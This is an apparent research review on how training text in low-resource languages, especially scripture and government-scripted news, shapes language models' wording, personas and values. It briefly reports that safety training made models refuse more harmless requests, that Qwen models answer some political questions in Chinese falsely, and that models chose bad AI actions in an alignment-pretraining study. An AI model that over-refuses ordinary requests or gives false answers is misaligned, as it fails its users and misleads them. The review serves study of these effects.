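Safety training transfers between languages fairly well. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), models that learned to refuse harmful requests improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training set as in those included. The training also often made them refuse more harmless requests. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that safety training in English alone improved behaviour in other languages. The study used models that handle images as well as text, and the training updated only the parts of the network identified as shared across languages.

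Transfer appears less reliable in some smaller languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) studied the internal direction associated with refusal in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and found that it transferred better one way than the other. The study used one model and machine-translated prompts, and none of its authors had native proficiency in the three languages.

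Refusal is also one of the easier behaviours to transfer from English to other languages, because developers train it heavily and the right response to a request for a bomb recipe is much the same everywhere. The right way to advise a younger sister about an elder brother depends more on culture, and English post-training may include few examples of such questions.

*Personality Vector* (2025) tested personality more directly by taking the parameter changes from training a model on English dialogue and adding them to Korean and Chinese models. Those models' personalities shifted in the intended direction, which suggests that the changes captured traits as well as English phrasing. Korean and Chinese both have a great deal of text, though, and transfer may be less reliable for languages with less. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that transfer alone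 rarely produced robust systems for Luxembourgish, even though the language is close to German, uses the same script as its larger neighbours and has a fairly strong presence online. That study examined performance rather than values, but a model that handles a language poorly will also have difficulty expressing a consistent character in it.

### Where a model represents its persona

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside a model that control its character traits. To find the pattern for rudeness, for example, researchers have the model write rude answers and polite ones. They average the model's internal activity for each set and subtract the polite average from the rude one. Adding the difference to the model's activity makes the model ruder.

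*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found such directions in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The main results also held for Apertus, though its earliest available version was 1.4% of the way through pretraining. In OLMo 3, post-training reduced the harmful traits mainly at the alignment step. The study covered evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour, so it doesn't show when a model learns traits like piety or deference to elders.

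*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a persona is the same across languages. The study tested Qwen3-32B, a multilingual model from China, in 31 languages. In each language, the model answered 50 questions as itself and again in 30 roles, including an angel, a shaman, an elder and a doctor. The difference between its average activity as itself and in the roles gives a direction called the assistant axis.

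Yoo and colleagues compared each language's axis with the English one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two separate English runs scored 0.969. Spanish scored 0.911 against English, and Swahili scored 0.378. The average was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for the middle group and 0.577 for low-resource languages. Two Swahili runs scored 0.886 against each other, so random variation cannot account for most of the gap between Swahili and English.

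In lower-resource languages, the model's ordinary state was also closer to its role-playing states, as measured along the English axis. This may mean that post-training has separated the assistant less clearly from the other characters the model can play. If so, a character from the local text might influence the assistant more easily.

The study does not show that this happens. A difference in direction is not evidence of what the assistant is like in Swahili, and it might come from poor translations, since GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no human checked them. The nine low-resource languages were Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili, and none of them is among the languages with the most religious web text. Yoo and colleagues had no access to Qwen's training data, so they could not test whether its sources were responsible.

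The amount of text is not the only factor. Chinese has one of the largest shares of web pages in the study, but its axis scored only 0.621 against English. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include a rule-following component, since Qwen models decline some political questions in Chinese or answer them falsely. If they are right, what a model learns in a language can change its persona in that language even when text is plentiful.

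### Whether pretraining text shapes the later assistant

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) shaped an assistant's character in post-training with a written constitution and synthetic text in which the model reflects on itself. They found clear changes in the model's revealed preferences. Pretraining text would matter little if post-training overwrote its effects.

A second experiment in English, like the one by Minder and colleagues, suggests that it does not. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the same web text and varied only the material about AI. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action as an AI assistant. Before post-training, the ordinary model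 chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a weaker and less consistent effect. It raised the rate of bad choices from 45% to 51%, but made no difference on a second set of questions the synthetic documents didn't cover. After post-training, this model behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct when a model has seen a lot of it. A skewed source may therefore not leave a matching bias in the finished assistant.

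The timing of the text may matter too. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10% of training before post-training. Minder and colleagues trained models on moral reflections during pretraining. When they added the same reflections only at the end, the models' value priorities did not change, although the models became harder to trick into harmful answers. The two experiments used different texts and tests, so they don't settle how well late additions work. This matters for low-resource languages because developers often add them to an existing model through continued pretraining. If Minder and colleagues are right, text added this late may change the model's values less than text included from the start.

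Both experiments used text closely tied to the assistant. In one, the documents described AI systems, and in the other, the same special marker introduced the reflections and later the assistant's answers. Scripture has no such link, so a model could learn to represent a prophet very well from a Fon Bible and never use that representation as an assistant, particularly since chat systems mark the assistant's turn the same way in every language. The experiments show that a small share of pretraining text can shape an assistant's character, but not that any text in the right language will do so.

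### What strong and weak transfer predict

If transfer is strong, a model forms its judgment in the shared middle layers, using mostly what it learned in English and other high-resource languages. The late layers then put the judgment into words, and for a low-resource language, the model learned that wording from whatever text was available. The source of that text would affect the model's wording but not its judgments. The woman whose brother has stopped speaking to her would get about the same advice as someone asking in English, perhaps with a blessing added. The advice would carry English-language assumptions, so it would not be neutral.

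If transfer is weak, the low-resource language has its own associations in the middle layers too, so the model's wording and judgments should both change. A model trained mostly on scripture might then advise the woman to forgive and obey, and one trained mostly on official news might tell her to go to the authorities.

Marks and colleagues describe a result that casts some doubt on the strong-transfer prediction, which assumes that a model can pick up a way of speaking without the outlook that goes with it. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states, the number it had in the late 1870s and the 1880s. The model seems to have inferred from the old-fashioned words that the speaker lived in the nineteenth century. Learning a scriptural register could likewise give a model old attitudes to marriage or authority. However,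 the bird-name result came from fine-tuning, which directly trains the assistant's answers, so the effect of pretraining text may be weaker.

Evidence on shared representations suggests strong transfer for languages like Spanish, while weak transfer is more plausible for languages like Swahili. Transfer may also vary between behaviours within one language. For example, refusals might carry over from English while family advice follows local text. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the language of the reasoning may matter as well as the language of the question. Effects can also spread from a language with skewed training text to other languages, as an experiment with Chinese state media shows, so English answers are not always an unaffected baseline.

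Weak transfer could also change a model's judgments by making it worse at processing the language. That should make its answers more erratic in every low-resource language. If the sources are affecting its judgments, its answers should instead shift towards the content of the religious text in Fon and of the news in Tigrinya.

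## What training on scripture does to output

Translation and speech systems trained on scripture have occasionally produced religious words where they do not belong. Nobody appears to have published a test of a model's moral judgments in a low-resource language where its training text is mostly scripture. Most of the detailed evidence on wording dates from before 2025 and comes from models much smaller than today's assistants. It shows how this contamination happens, but current rates could be quite different.

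### A Guarani Mbya translator

In *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) counted biblical contamination in a machine translator from Guarani Mbya into English. About 8,000 people speak Guarani Mbya, mostly in the south and south-east of Brazil. The team was working with a Guarani community in São Paulo on writing tools for high-school students. They call Bible text "culturally toxic" in this setting because many Indigenous communities connect missionary translations with colonial violence, but they acknowledge that the Bible is sacred to many people, some of them Indigenous.

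The team fine-tuned a German-to-English translator with 315 million parameters on two kinds of text. The first was 6,340 New Testament verses in Guarani Mbya and English, and the second was 3,155 sentence pairs from a dictionary, traditional tales and teaching material. They kept back 300 sentences of the second kind to test everyday language, and the Gospel of Matthew to test biblical language.

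The table gives average BLEU scores, which measure on a scale of 0 to 100 how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Text used for fine-tuning | BLEU, everyday sentences | BLEU, Bible verses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| New Testament in Guarani Mbya | 7 | 24 |
| New Testament in 10 related languages | 4 | 11 |
| New Testament in 39 Indigenous languages | 6 | 16 |
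| Dictionary and tales | 11 | 3 |
| Guarani Mbya New Testament, then dictionary and tales | 15 | 11 |
| Guarani Mbya New Testament, dictionary and tales together | 15 | 28 |

A model trained on the New Testament alone translated everyday sentences poorly, scoring 7. In a separate test, training on 1,000 pairs from the dictionary set gave the same score. Adding the verses to the full dictionary set still raised the score from 11 to 15. However, the test favours the models trained on the dictionary set, because its sentences come from the same dictionary and tales. Even 15 is a low score, and scores for individual sentences varied widely.

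A translation model whose only Guarani Mbya training text was the New Testament put biblical language into its translations. It translated "Is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you", which is almost exactly what Jesus asks a blind man in Luke. The researchers published 15 sample translations from this model and marked biblical language in all of them.

All 300 everyday translations from the model trained on both kinds of text together were read and marked for anything that might have come from the Bible. Two cases were clear because the word "Jesus" appeared. In one, a sentence about a man killing three tapirs became "he killed three of the jesus". Another 12 were possible. In one of these, a warning not to spill the tea became "do you not untie the strap of your sandals or sandals?", which recalls John the Baptist's remark that he is not worthy to untie the strap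 of Jesus's sandals.

### How uncertain the count is

The two clear cases make up 0.7% of the 300 sentences, and all 14 cases make up 4.7%. If the sentences were a random sample of everyday language, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 2.4% for the clear cases and from about 2.6% to 7.7% for all 14. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the sentences come from the same few tales.

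The 12 possible cases also depend on judgment, and some are stronger than others. The sandals are hard to explain without the New Testament, and so is a translation in which a stone comes out of a tomb and something like a man opens the door. The evidence for "a bagel of dust" is much weaker. Another marked translation, "if i die, i die", resembles a line from the Book of Esther, but the team did not use the Old Testament, where Esther appears.

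One possibly biblical error probably came from the dictionary. The model translated a phrase about sawing as "small tree with adjective subordinate prayer", and the team marked "prayer" as possibly biblical. The dictionary's translations were in Portuguese, and the team had used a commercial translation service to put them into English. In Portuguese, *oração* means both "prayer" and "clause", and *oração subordinada adjetiva* is the ordinary term for an adjective clause, so the service could easily have mistranslated a grammatical note.

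A count for the model trained only on the dictionary and tales would help to separate such accidents from contamination, but Domingues and colleagues did not make one. They published 15 of that model's translations and marked none of them. Even if those 15 were a random sample, a true rate of almost one in five could still have produced no cases. The readers also knew which model they were checking and were looking for biblical language, which may have led them to mark more.

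Despite these doubts, the rate seems low given that two-thirds of the training pairs were Bible verses. A low rate would make sense if the input shifts the mix of domains the model draws on, since a sentence about peccaries or a hunting trip is much more like the tales than the Gospels.

The contaminated sentences were also poor translations in other ways. Their average BLEU score was about 9, compared with 15 for the whole test. Contamination itself lowers the score, since a wrong word cannot match the reference, but several of these translations have almost nothing in common with the original sentence. The model may output verses from its training data when it cannot parse the input, much as Google Translate did with meaningless strings in 2018. If so, contamination should decline as a model gets better at processing the language, even if the share of scripture stays the same.

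### Yucatec Maya and the share of scripture

*On the Ethics and Linguistic Impacts of Using the Bible* (2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, examined translation from Yucatec Maya, a language of south-eastern Mexico, into Spanish. The author fine-tuned TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model adapted for translation, and T5S, a smaller Spanish model. Across seven conditions, the Bible's share of the training text ranged from 0% to 100%.

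Translation quality fell as the share of Bible text in the training data rose, with every increase for TowerInstruct and less regularly for T5S. Adding more training text did not help either model when most of it was biblical.

The thesis used two measures to check whether the output had moved towards the Bible. The first used BETO, a Spanish language model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Comparing these lists shows whether a set of translations resembles biblical Spanish, even if it contains no verses. The thesis calls such a shift "semantic drift". It is a change in the translations' content and style, not in the model's values.

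The second measure looked for n-grams, which are sequences of n words, such as "the kingdom of God". It used a log-likelihood ratio to test whether biblical phrases were more common than chance would explain. The usual form for comparing a phrase in two texts is:

G² = 2 · [a · ln(a / A) + b · ln(b / B)]

Here a and b are the number of times the phrase occurs in each text, and A and B are the numbers expected if it were equally common in both. A term is zero if its count is zero. Suppose a phrase occurs 20 times in one model's output and 5 times in an equally long output from another. The expected count is 12.5 for each, and G² is about 9.6. Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

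By the same calculation, two occurrences can establish little. If the Guarani Mbya translator trained without the Bible had produced no "Jesus" in equally long output, the comparison would be two against zero, and G² would be only about 2.8. A person can still see that "Jesus" does not belong in a sentence about tapirs. Statistics of this kind are better at detecting a general change in phrasing than a few absurd sentences.

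Semantic drift was negligible except when T5S was trained on only a subset of the Bible data. This partly agrees with the Guarani Mbya study, where contamination was also most obvious when the model had no everyday text to train on. But TowerInstruct showed negligible drift even with only Bible text. It is more than 20 times the size of the Guarani Mbya translator, and its general training may have established patterns of Spanish usage that a few thousand verses could not change.

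The two studies also measured different things. A reader notices one strange sentence in 20, but that sentence barely changes an average over all of them. If 5% of translations moved 0.2 closer to biblical Spanish on a scale where 1 means identical, the average would move by 0.01. The thesis could therefore find negligible semantic drift in a model that occasionally produces a verse.

The two studies also seem to disagree about quality, since adding Bible text improved the Guarani Mbya translator. Domingues and colleagues kept all their everyday sentences and added verses, whereas a rising Bible share, as in the thesis, can mean that verses replace other text. Extra scripture may help when it is added to everything else available, and do harm when it replaces better material.

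The thesis also includes a survey of 84 Yucatec Maya speakers. They broadly supported developing machine translation but worried about who would control the data, training text with a colonial history, and outsiders extracting the community's knowledge for their own benefit. So small a survey is a limited guide to what speakers in general think, but it suggests that some may object to training on missionary translations even if no trace of them appears in the output.

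*Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) took a similar view and excluded all religious text from its training data. It calls the use of Bible data dangerous, citing the Guarani Mbya study. The count in that study supports a milder conclusion about the output, but the historical objection to using Bible data does not depend on the count.

### Poor translation without religious words

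Training on religious text can leave a translation model weak on other subjects, even if its output never mentions God. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports that models trained only on religious text scored 67% lower on news than on religious text when translating into Zulu, 69% lower for Swahili and 71% lower for Tswana. These three languages had between 667,000 and 872,000 religious training examples each, and scores generally fell further for languages with less religious text.

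Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, with only 23,000 religious examples but the smallest loss, at 59%, perhaps because it is so similar to English, the source language. Such losses may simply reflect missing vocabulary. A Bible does not contain the words for an interest rate or a penalty shoot-out, so a translation model trained only on scripture will get them wrong, whether or not it substitutes biblical ones.

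Testing a scripture-trained model on more scripture hides this problem. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of Guinea-Bissau Creole, finds this weakness in the tests used in earlier work. In the Guarani Mbya results, the translator trained only on the New Testament scored 24 on Bible verses but 7 on everyday sentences.

Researchers still rely on the Bible when a language has little other text. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) describes a translation model for Tangkhul, a language of north-eastern India, trained mainly on a parallel Bible. About the first 31,000 rows of its data are verses, followed by some stories and conversation. The paper acknowledges that religious text differs greatly from conversation and news in vocabulary, register and sentence structure.

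### Speech recognition and missing words

In 2023, Meta released speech recognition models for 1,107 languages, trained on recordings of people reading the New Testament. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these models put too many religious words into their transcripts.

The researchers could not find speakers of most of the languages, so they automatically classed a word as suspect if it was at least twice as frequent in the New Testament data as in text from Common Crawl. They then had the models transcribe recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles in 51 languages, and compared the transcripts with those of models trained on similar Wikipedia readings. On average, the suspect words' share of the output was 0.7 percentage points higher for the models trained on scripture. In many languages there was no difference.

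The word lists were crude. The English one included "you", "that" and "they", along with "jesus", which both models produced equally often. The team consulted native speakers of the languages with the largest differences. A Mongolian speaker said most of the listed words were ordinary vocabulary. Only two words on the Persian list were religious, "Jesus" and a word meaning "spirit" or "ghost". The scripture model produced these four times in all, and the other model never did. The scripture model also wrote the Persian word for "hand" 15 times as often as the other model, an error that a search for religious vocabulary would miss.

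Pratap and colleagues conclude that the bias is only slight, which is reasonable for transcription. They also offer the result as reassurance to those worried that religious text might tilt the models towards a particular world view. The test cannot support that, because a speech recogniser only transcribes what someone says and does not generate statements of its own that could reflect a world view.

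Their ethical consultation was narrow too. They asked Christian ethicists, who thought most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred for machine learning. The Yucatec Maya speakers and the team in Brazil raised a different objection, about the role of these translations in colonisation.

A model that fills in a missing word is much less constrained in its output than a speech recogniser. Lignos and colleagues say that models trained on text from the Jehovah's Witnesses frequently complete sentences with biblical names, citing as evidence an example in Twi, a major language of Ghana. The example comes from *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* by Azunre, Osei and colleagues (2021), who further trained a multilingual model that did not cover Twi on the Twi part of JW300, the corpus of Witnesses' publications.

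Azunre and colleagues gave a compact version of the model two sentences, each with a word missing. One meant "This presented a difficult problem for ___", and the five likeliest completions were the Twi for "me", "Adam", "him", "the house" and "Satan". The other began "This situation made my father", and none of its five completions was a biblical name. The published evidence is two biblical names among ten completions, which is weak support for saying this happens "frequently".

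The sentence that the model completed with Adam and Satan is about trouble coming upon someone, which the Witnesses often write about. A sentence about bus fares might not have produced those names. Lignos and colleagues point out that such completions are grammatically correct but suggest that the model has not generalised far beyond religious text. Azunre and colleagues say the same names show a strong religious bias, though they had no model trained on other Twi text for comparison.

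The speech, translation and completion results use different measures, so their rates are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that training text has more influence when the input constrains the output less. A recording largely determines its transcript, while many words could fill a blank in a sentence. An assistant giving advice is even less constrained, so religious phrasing could be more common in its answers than in translations. But current assistants have far more general training than any of these systems and also go through post-training, both of which could offset this.

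### Moral judgments

The results above concern wording, not values. A few studies have come closer to testing values by training models on religious text and then asking them about ethics or hatred, but none of them tested a model that knows a low-resource language mainly from scripture and was otherwise trained on other languages.

In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2 Medium, a small English model from 2019, on religious texts. They made five versions, one each for the Bible, the Quran, the Pali canon of Buddhism, the Vedas of Hinduism and the Tanakh, or Hebrew Bible. They then tested each version on recognising hate speech against religious groups and non-religious people.

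Every version trained on scripture did better than the original model, which had an F1 score of 53.3%. The Vedas version reached 67.1%, the Bible version 62.4% and the Pali version only 54.4%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the spiritual content of religious texts can help models with tasks of human concern.

The pattern of the gains gives some reason to doubt this. The model improved least at recognising hatred of Hindus, by about 7 points, compared with 15 for hatred of Jews. If the Vedas had taught it respect for Hindus, its gain there should have been the largest. No version was trained on an equal amount of secular text, so any further training might have produced similar gains. A model can also raise its F1 by answering "hate speech" more often, without understanding the subject any better.

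Recognising hate speech is different from holding a moral view. A model could correctly identify an insult to Muslims and still give a woman harsh advice about divorce. Liu and colleagues also gave existing models two questionnaires on religious attitudes, and most of the models scored as somewhat or highly religious. However, they report only hate-speech results for the retrained versions of GPT-2. Comparing questionnaire answers before and after the extra training would have tested more directly whether scripture changes values.

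Models that are more religious reportedly tend to be better at detecting hate speech, but the evidence is uneven. Vicuna and Tulu 2, two chat models that the questionnaire placed in the same non-religious category, scored 9% and 56%.

An older experiment did examine moral judgments directly. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used an English sentence encoder, which represents sentences as numbers, as BETO does, and does not write answers. They compared a question such as "Should I kill people?" with "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not", and calculated:

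score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

Here cos is cosine similarity, and a high score counts as approval. The team averaged the score over ten phrasings of the question and ranked more than 100 actions from most to least approved. They then retrained the encoder on different collections and compared the rankings. One collection combined four religious sources (the Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon and Buddhist texts) with the constitutions of 193 countries. The others contained news and old books.

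Some differences in the rankings fit the content of the training text. With the religious and constitutional text, having a life partner ranked sixth and going to church ranked 11th. Going to church ranked between 19th and 94th with the three news collections and between 57th and 110th with the collections of old books. But we can't tell how much scripture contributed, because the constitutional text mixed in with it also deals with marriage and worship.

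Other results suggest that the rankings are a poor measure of morality. With the religious and constitutional text, "kill people" came 67th and "be moral" 121st. Travelling to Germany came second, although no passage in the collection mentioned it. Schramowski and colleagues warn against comparing very different actions, and found that the original encoder's rating of harming people changed from negative to positive when they described the people with enough pleasant adjectives. Their experiment shows that retraining changes a model's associations, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model would advise.

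*Six Llamas*, a comparison of religious ethics, tests something closer to an assistant's behaviour. According to Pulse Augur's *LLMs fine-tuned on religious texts show distinct ethical reasoning patterns*, a machine-written summary, the researchers adapted Llama language models to the texts of different religions and asked them and a control the same ethical questions. The adapted models' reasoning matched their religious traditions and differed from the original model's. Their answers also varied more on contested subjects when the researchers made word choice more random.

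This suggests that religious text can change moral reasoning as well as vocabulary, at least when it is the last thing a model trains on. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, in this case on religious text alone. In ordinary pretraining, the Bible in Fon or Bemba is a tiny part of a multilingual corpus, and extensive post-training follows. The effect could be much weaker there, or absent if the model takes its moral judgments from English.

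Scripture in the prompt can also affect a model that has had no extra training on it. *FaithfulBench* (2026) cites experiments in which adding scripture to the prompt raised larger models' scores on VirtueBench, a test of virtuous behaviour, but not smaller models' scores. It also changed how a model played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. This change appeared when the model could deliberate first.

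Larger and smaller models gave different results, so findings from GPT-2 or a 2020 sentence encoder may not apply to current assistants. But these experiments put scripture in the prompt, and the models may have treated it as guidance. An assistant that learned Fon mostly from the Bible would have no scripture in its prompt when a user asks about a quarrel over land.

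## What training on state media does to output

The evidence about state media is stronger than the evidence about scripture because one team trained a language model on government-scripted news and compared that model with others trained on different text. The news was in Chinese, a high-resource language, but state outlets supply a much larger share of web text in several low-resource languages than in Chinese.

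### How much web text comes from state outlets

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted the state-media pages in FineWeb2 and FineWeb, its English counterpart. They started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates state and public media companies around the world. They used a language model to generate candidate web addresses for each company's outlets, then checked them by hand. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages.

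State Media Monitor sorts companies into seven classes by their funding, their ownership and governance, and who controls their editorial decisions. Li and colleagues labelled the three most controlled classes "controlled" and the other four "independent". An outlet labelled "independent" may still depend on public money, as the BBC does.

The table gives their figures for some of the languages with high shares, and for Chinese. The last three columns break down only the state-media pages.

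| Language | All pages in FineWeb2 | Share from state media | Controlled | Independent | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0% | 37.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% | 38.5% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.59 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
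| Amharic | 428,000 | 6.5% | 43.7% | 56.3% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Tibetan | 161,000 | 4.4% | 97.9% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% | 0.5% |

The dataset excludes languages with fewer than 100,000 pages, including Fon, Dyula and others whose text is nearly all religious. State media is a problem in somewhat larger languages, which have enough readers for a government to run a news site.

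These shares are far lower than the share of scripture in Fon, but they probably understate state media's influence on political questions. State outlets write constantly about leaders, ministries and borders, so they probably supply more than 17.8% of the Uyghur pages on those subjects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a share of news pages would be better than a share of all pages, but they did not calculate one.

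In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% by mid-2025. The steep rise at the end came mainly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, since the number of controlled pages changed much less. The data for other languages stops in mid-2024. If the broadcasters that publish in Hausa, Māori and Scottish Gaelic also block crawlers, later collections will have less news in those languages, and more of what remains may come from controlled outlets.

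### Which governments the pages come from

In Uyghur, the label "controlled" could cover both Chinese government outlets and a strong critic of Beijing, Radio Free Asia, whose Uyghur service reported on the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia, Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, from independent to controlled. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, including those before the change.

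Li and colleagues do not list the outlets for each language, but their totals for each country narrow the possibilities. About 29,500 Uyghur pages come from state media, some 12,000 of them from unlabelled outlets. Practically all the pages from Chinese and American outlets have a label, so the 12,000 must come from other countries. Turkey and Kazakhstan are plausible sources, since both have Uyghur communities and each has well over 100,000 unlabelled pages in languages other than English. The 17.8% therefore does not measure Beijing's influence, because at least two-fifths of the Uyghur state-media pages come from neither the Chinese nor the American government, and the totals do not show how the remaining 17,000 divide between the two.

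The same arithmetic shows that much of the state-media text in some other languages comes from abroad. Turkmen has about 19,800 state-media pages, but Turkmenistan's outlets supply only about 9,000 non-English pages, so more than half of the Turkmen pages must come from other countries. Hausa has about 40,000 state-media pages, but Nigeria's state outlets supply just 323 non-English pages, so nearly all of the Hausa pages must also come from elsewhere. The BBC, Deutsche Welle and Radio France Internationale all publish in Hausa. By contrast, Cambodia's outlets could account for about three-quarters of the Khmer total, and New Zealand's outlets supply about as many non-English pages as the Māori total of roughly 11,400.

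State media can make up a large share of the text in a language without one government dominating it. Turkmen readers can find both official news from Ashgabat and foreign coverage, and a model trained on both would learn two different ways of writing about the country's president. A Hausa model might instead learn a European broadcaster's view of Nigeria. This could happen even if the broadcaster is independent, because independence concerns who controls the editors, not how they see the world.

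### Answers that draw on retrieved state media

State media can affect a model's answer even if the model never trained on it. Many assistants use retrieval, meaning they search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before answering. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B about each territory in English and in the claimants' languages.

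In one setting, a question in Russian retrieved articles only from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only from Ukrainian outlets. In another, every question retrieved articles from all the claimants' outlets. The team also compared articles written in English, mostly for foreign readers, with articles in each country's own languages.

Their measure of bias was:

Δ = (C − N) / N

C is how often a model's answers agree with Wikipedia about who owns a territory when the question is in the language of the country that controls it, and N is the average for the other claimants' languages. If C is 80% and N is 40%, Δ is 100%. A model that answered the same way in every language would have a Δ of zero.

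When models retrieved English-language articles from one country's outlets, Δ exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R. Articles in the country's own language had a weaker effect. English articles written for foreigners may be more partisan, or claims in English may influence models' answers more. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Retrieving articles from all the claimants' outlets made answers more consistent across languages.

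Retrieving state media made English answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 settings and more in two. Retrieving Wikipedia increased agreement in seven of eight settings, as expected, because Wikipedia was also the standard of correctness. The differences between languages are better evidence because they depend less on Wikipedia being right.

Li and colleagues suggest that retrieving from one country's outlets approximates the situation of a language whose sources come mostly from one state. An assistant that searches the web to answer a political question in Khmer may well be in that situation. However, a model can simply repeat the claims of an article in its prompt, so retrieval doesn't test whether a model retains a government's outlook from articles it was trained on months earlier.

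### Government-scripted text on the Chinese web

Waight, Yang and colleagues examined that question in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them about China. They define state-coordinated media as news that the state has scripted or curated, and they used two collections of it. One consists of articles that party and commercial newspapers printed on the central government's orders between 2012 and 2022. The other comes from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows users approved news. Without duplicates, the two collections contain about 620,000 articles.

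To see how much of this text reaches training data, the team compared it with the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text. They counted two documents as a match when their five-word sequences had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2. Two documents with 500 different sequences each, for example, would have to share at least 100. Two research assistants read pairs just above this threshold and saw signs of copying in 86% and 95% of them.

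About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated news. Only 0.13% matched a similar number of Chinese Wikipedia articles in the same test. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state-coordinated news ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at around the overall rate.

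Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest included pages from the sites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer. Most shared only some passages with an official article, or only the standard phrases that officials and journalists use for political subjects.

The figures for Uyghur and Turkmen may be too low, because WorldStateMedia identifies state media by web address, which misses official text copied to other sites. By that method, state media makes up 0.2% of Chinese pages. Text matching finds about eight times as much, although the two studies used different collections and definitions. Nobody appears to have run a text-matching study in a low-resource language, where official text may spread less because there are fewer websites to copy it.

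### Phrases that commercial models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs of state-coordinated text in it. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated news and 993 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from the GPT and Claude 3 families the first ten words of each phrase and checked how closely the continuation matched the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, and did at least as well on these as on the other phrases.

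The team counted text as a match even if up to 40% of the characters differed, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. One official phrase ends by describing countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model's version, about countries that want to develop while keeping their distinctive culture, counted as memorised. A model could produce a match like this from a general familiarity with official prose.

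However, many matches were much closer, and the team estimated that state-coordinated phrases were not inherently easier to predict. Models also reproduced some three-sentence passages from scripted articles. The results make it very likely that these models were trained on official Chinese text, but they do not show what effect it had.

### Continued pretraining on scripted news

To measure an effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on more text. They repeated the procedure with three Chinese collections:

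- news articles that the government had scripted
- articles from state-controlled newspapers that it had not scripted, with similar subjects, dates and lengths
- ordinary web documents of similar length from CulturaX, excluding text from the other two collections

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions. They then asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. For each question, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with one from a version of Llama 2 that had only the English fine-tuning, and chose the answer more favourable to China.

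After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80% of the comparisons, when it would have won about half if the extra text had made no difference. All three collections moved the answers in China's favour, but scripted news moved them the most.

The controls make this experiment valuable. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the model's answers more favorable to the government, so a difference between Chinese and English answers is not by itself a sign of propaganda. The unscripted articles control for subject and Chinese newspaper style. Scripted articles had a larger effect, most likely because of how the government wrote them. The comparison may understate the influence of state control, since the state also controlled the newspapers that published the unscripted articles.

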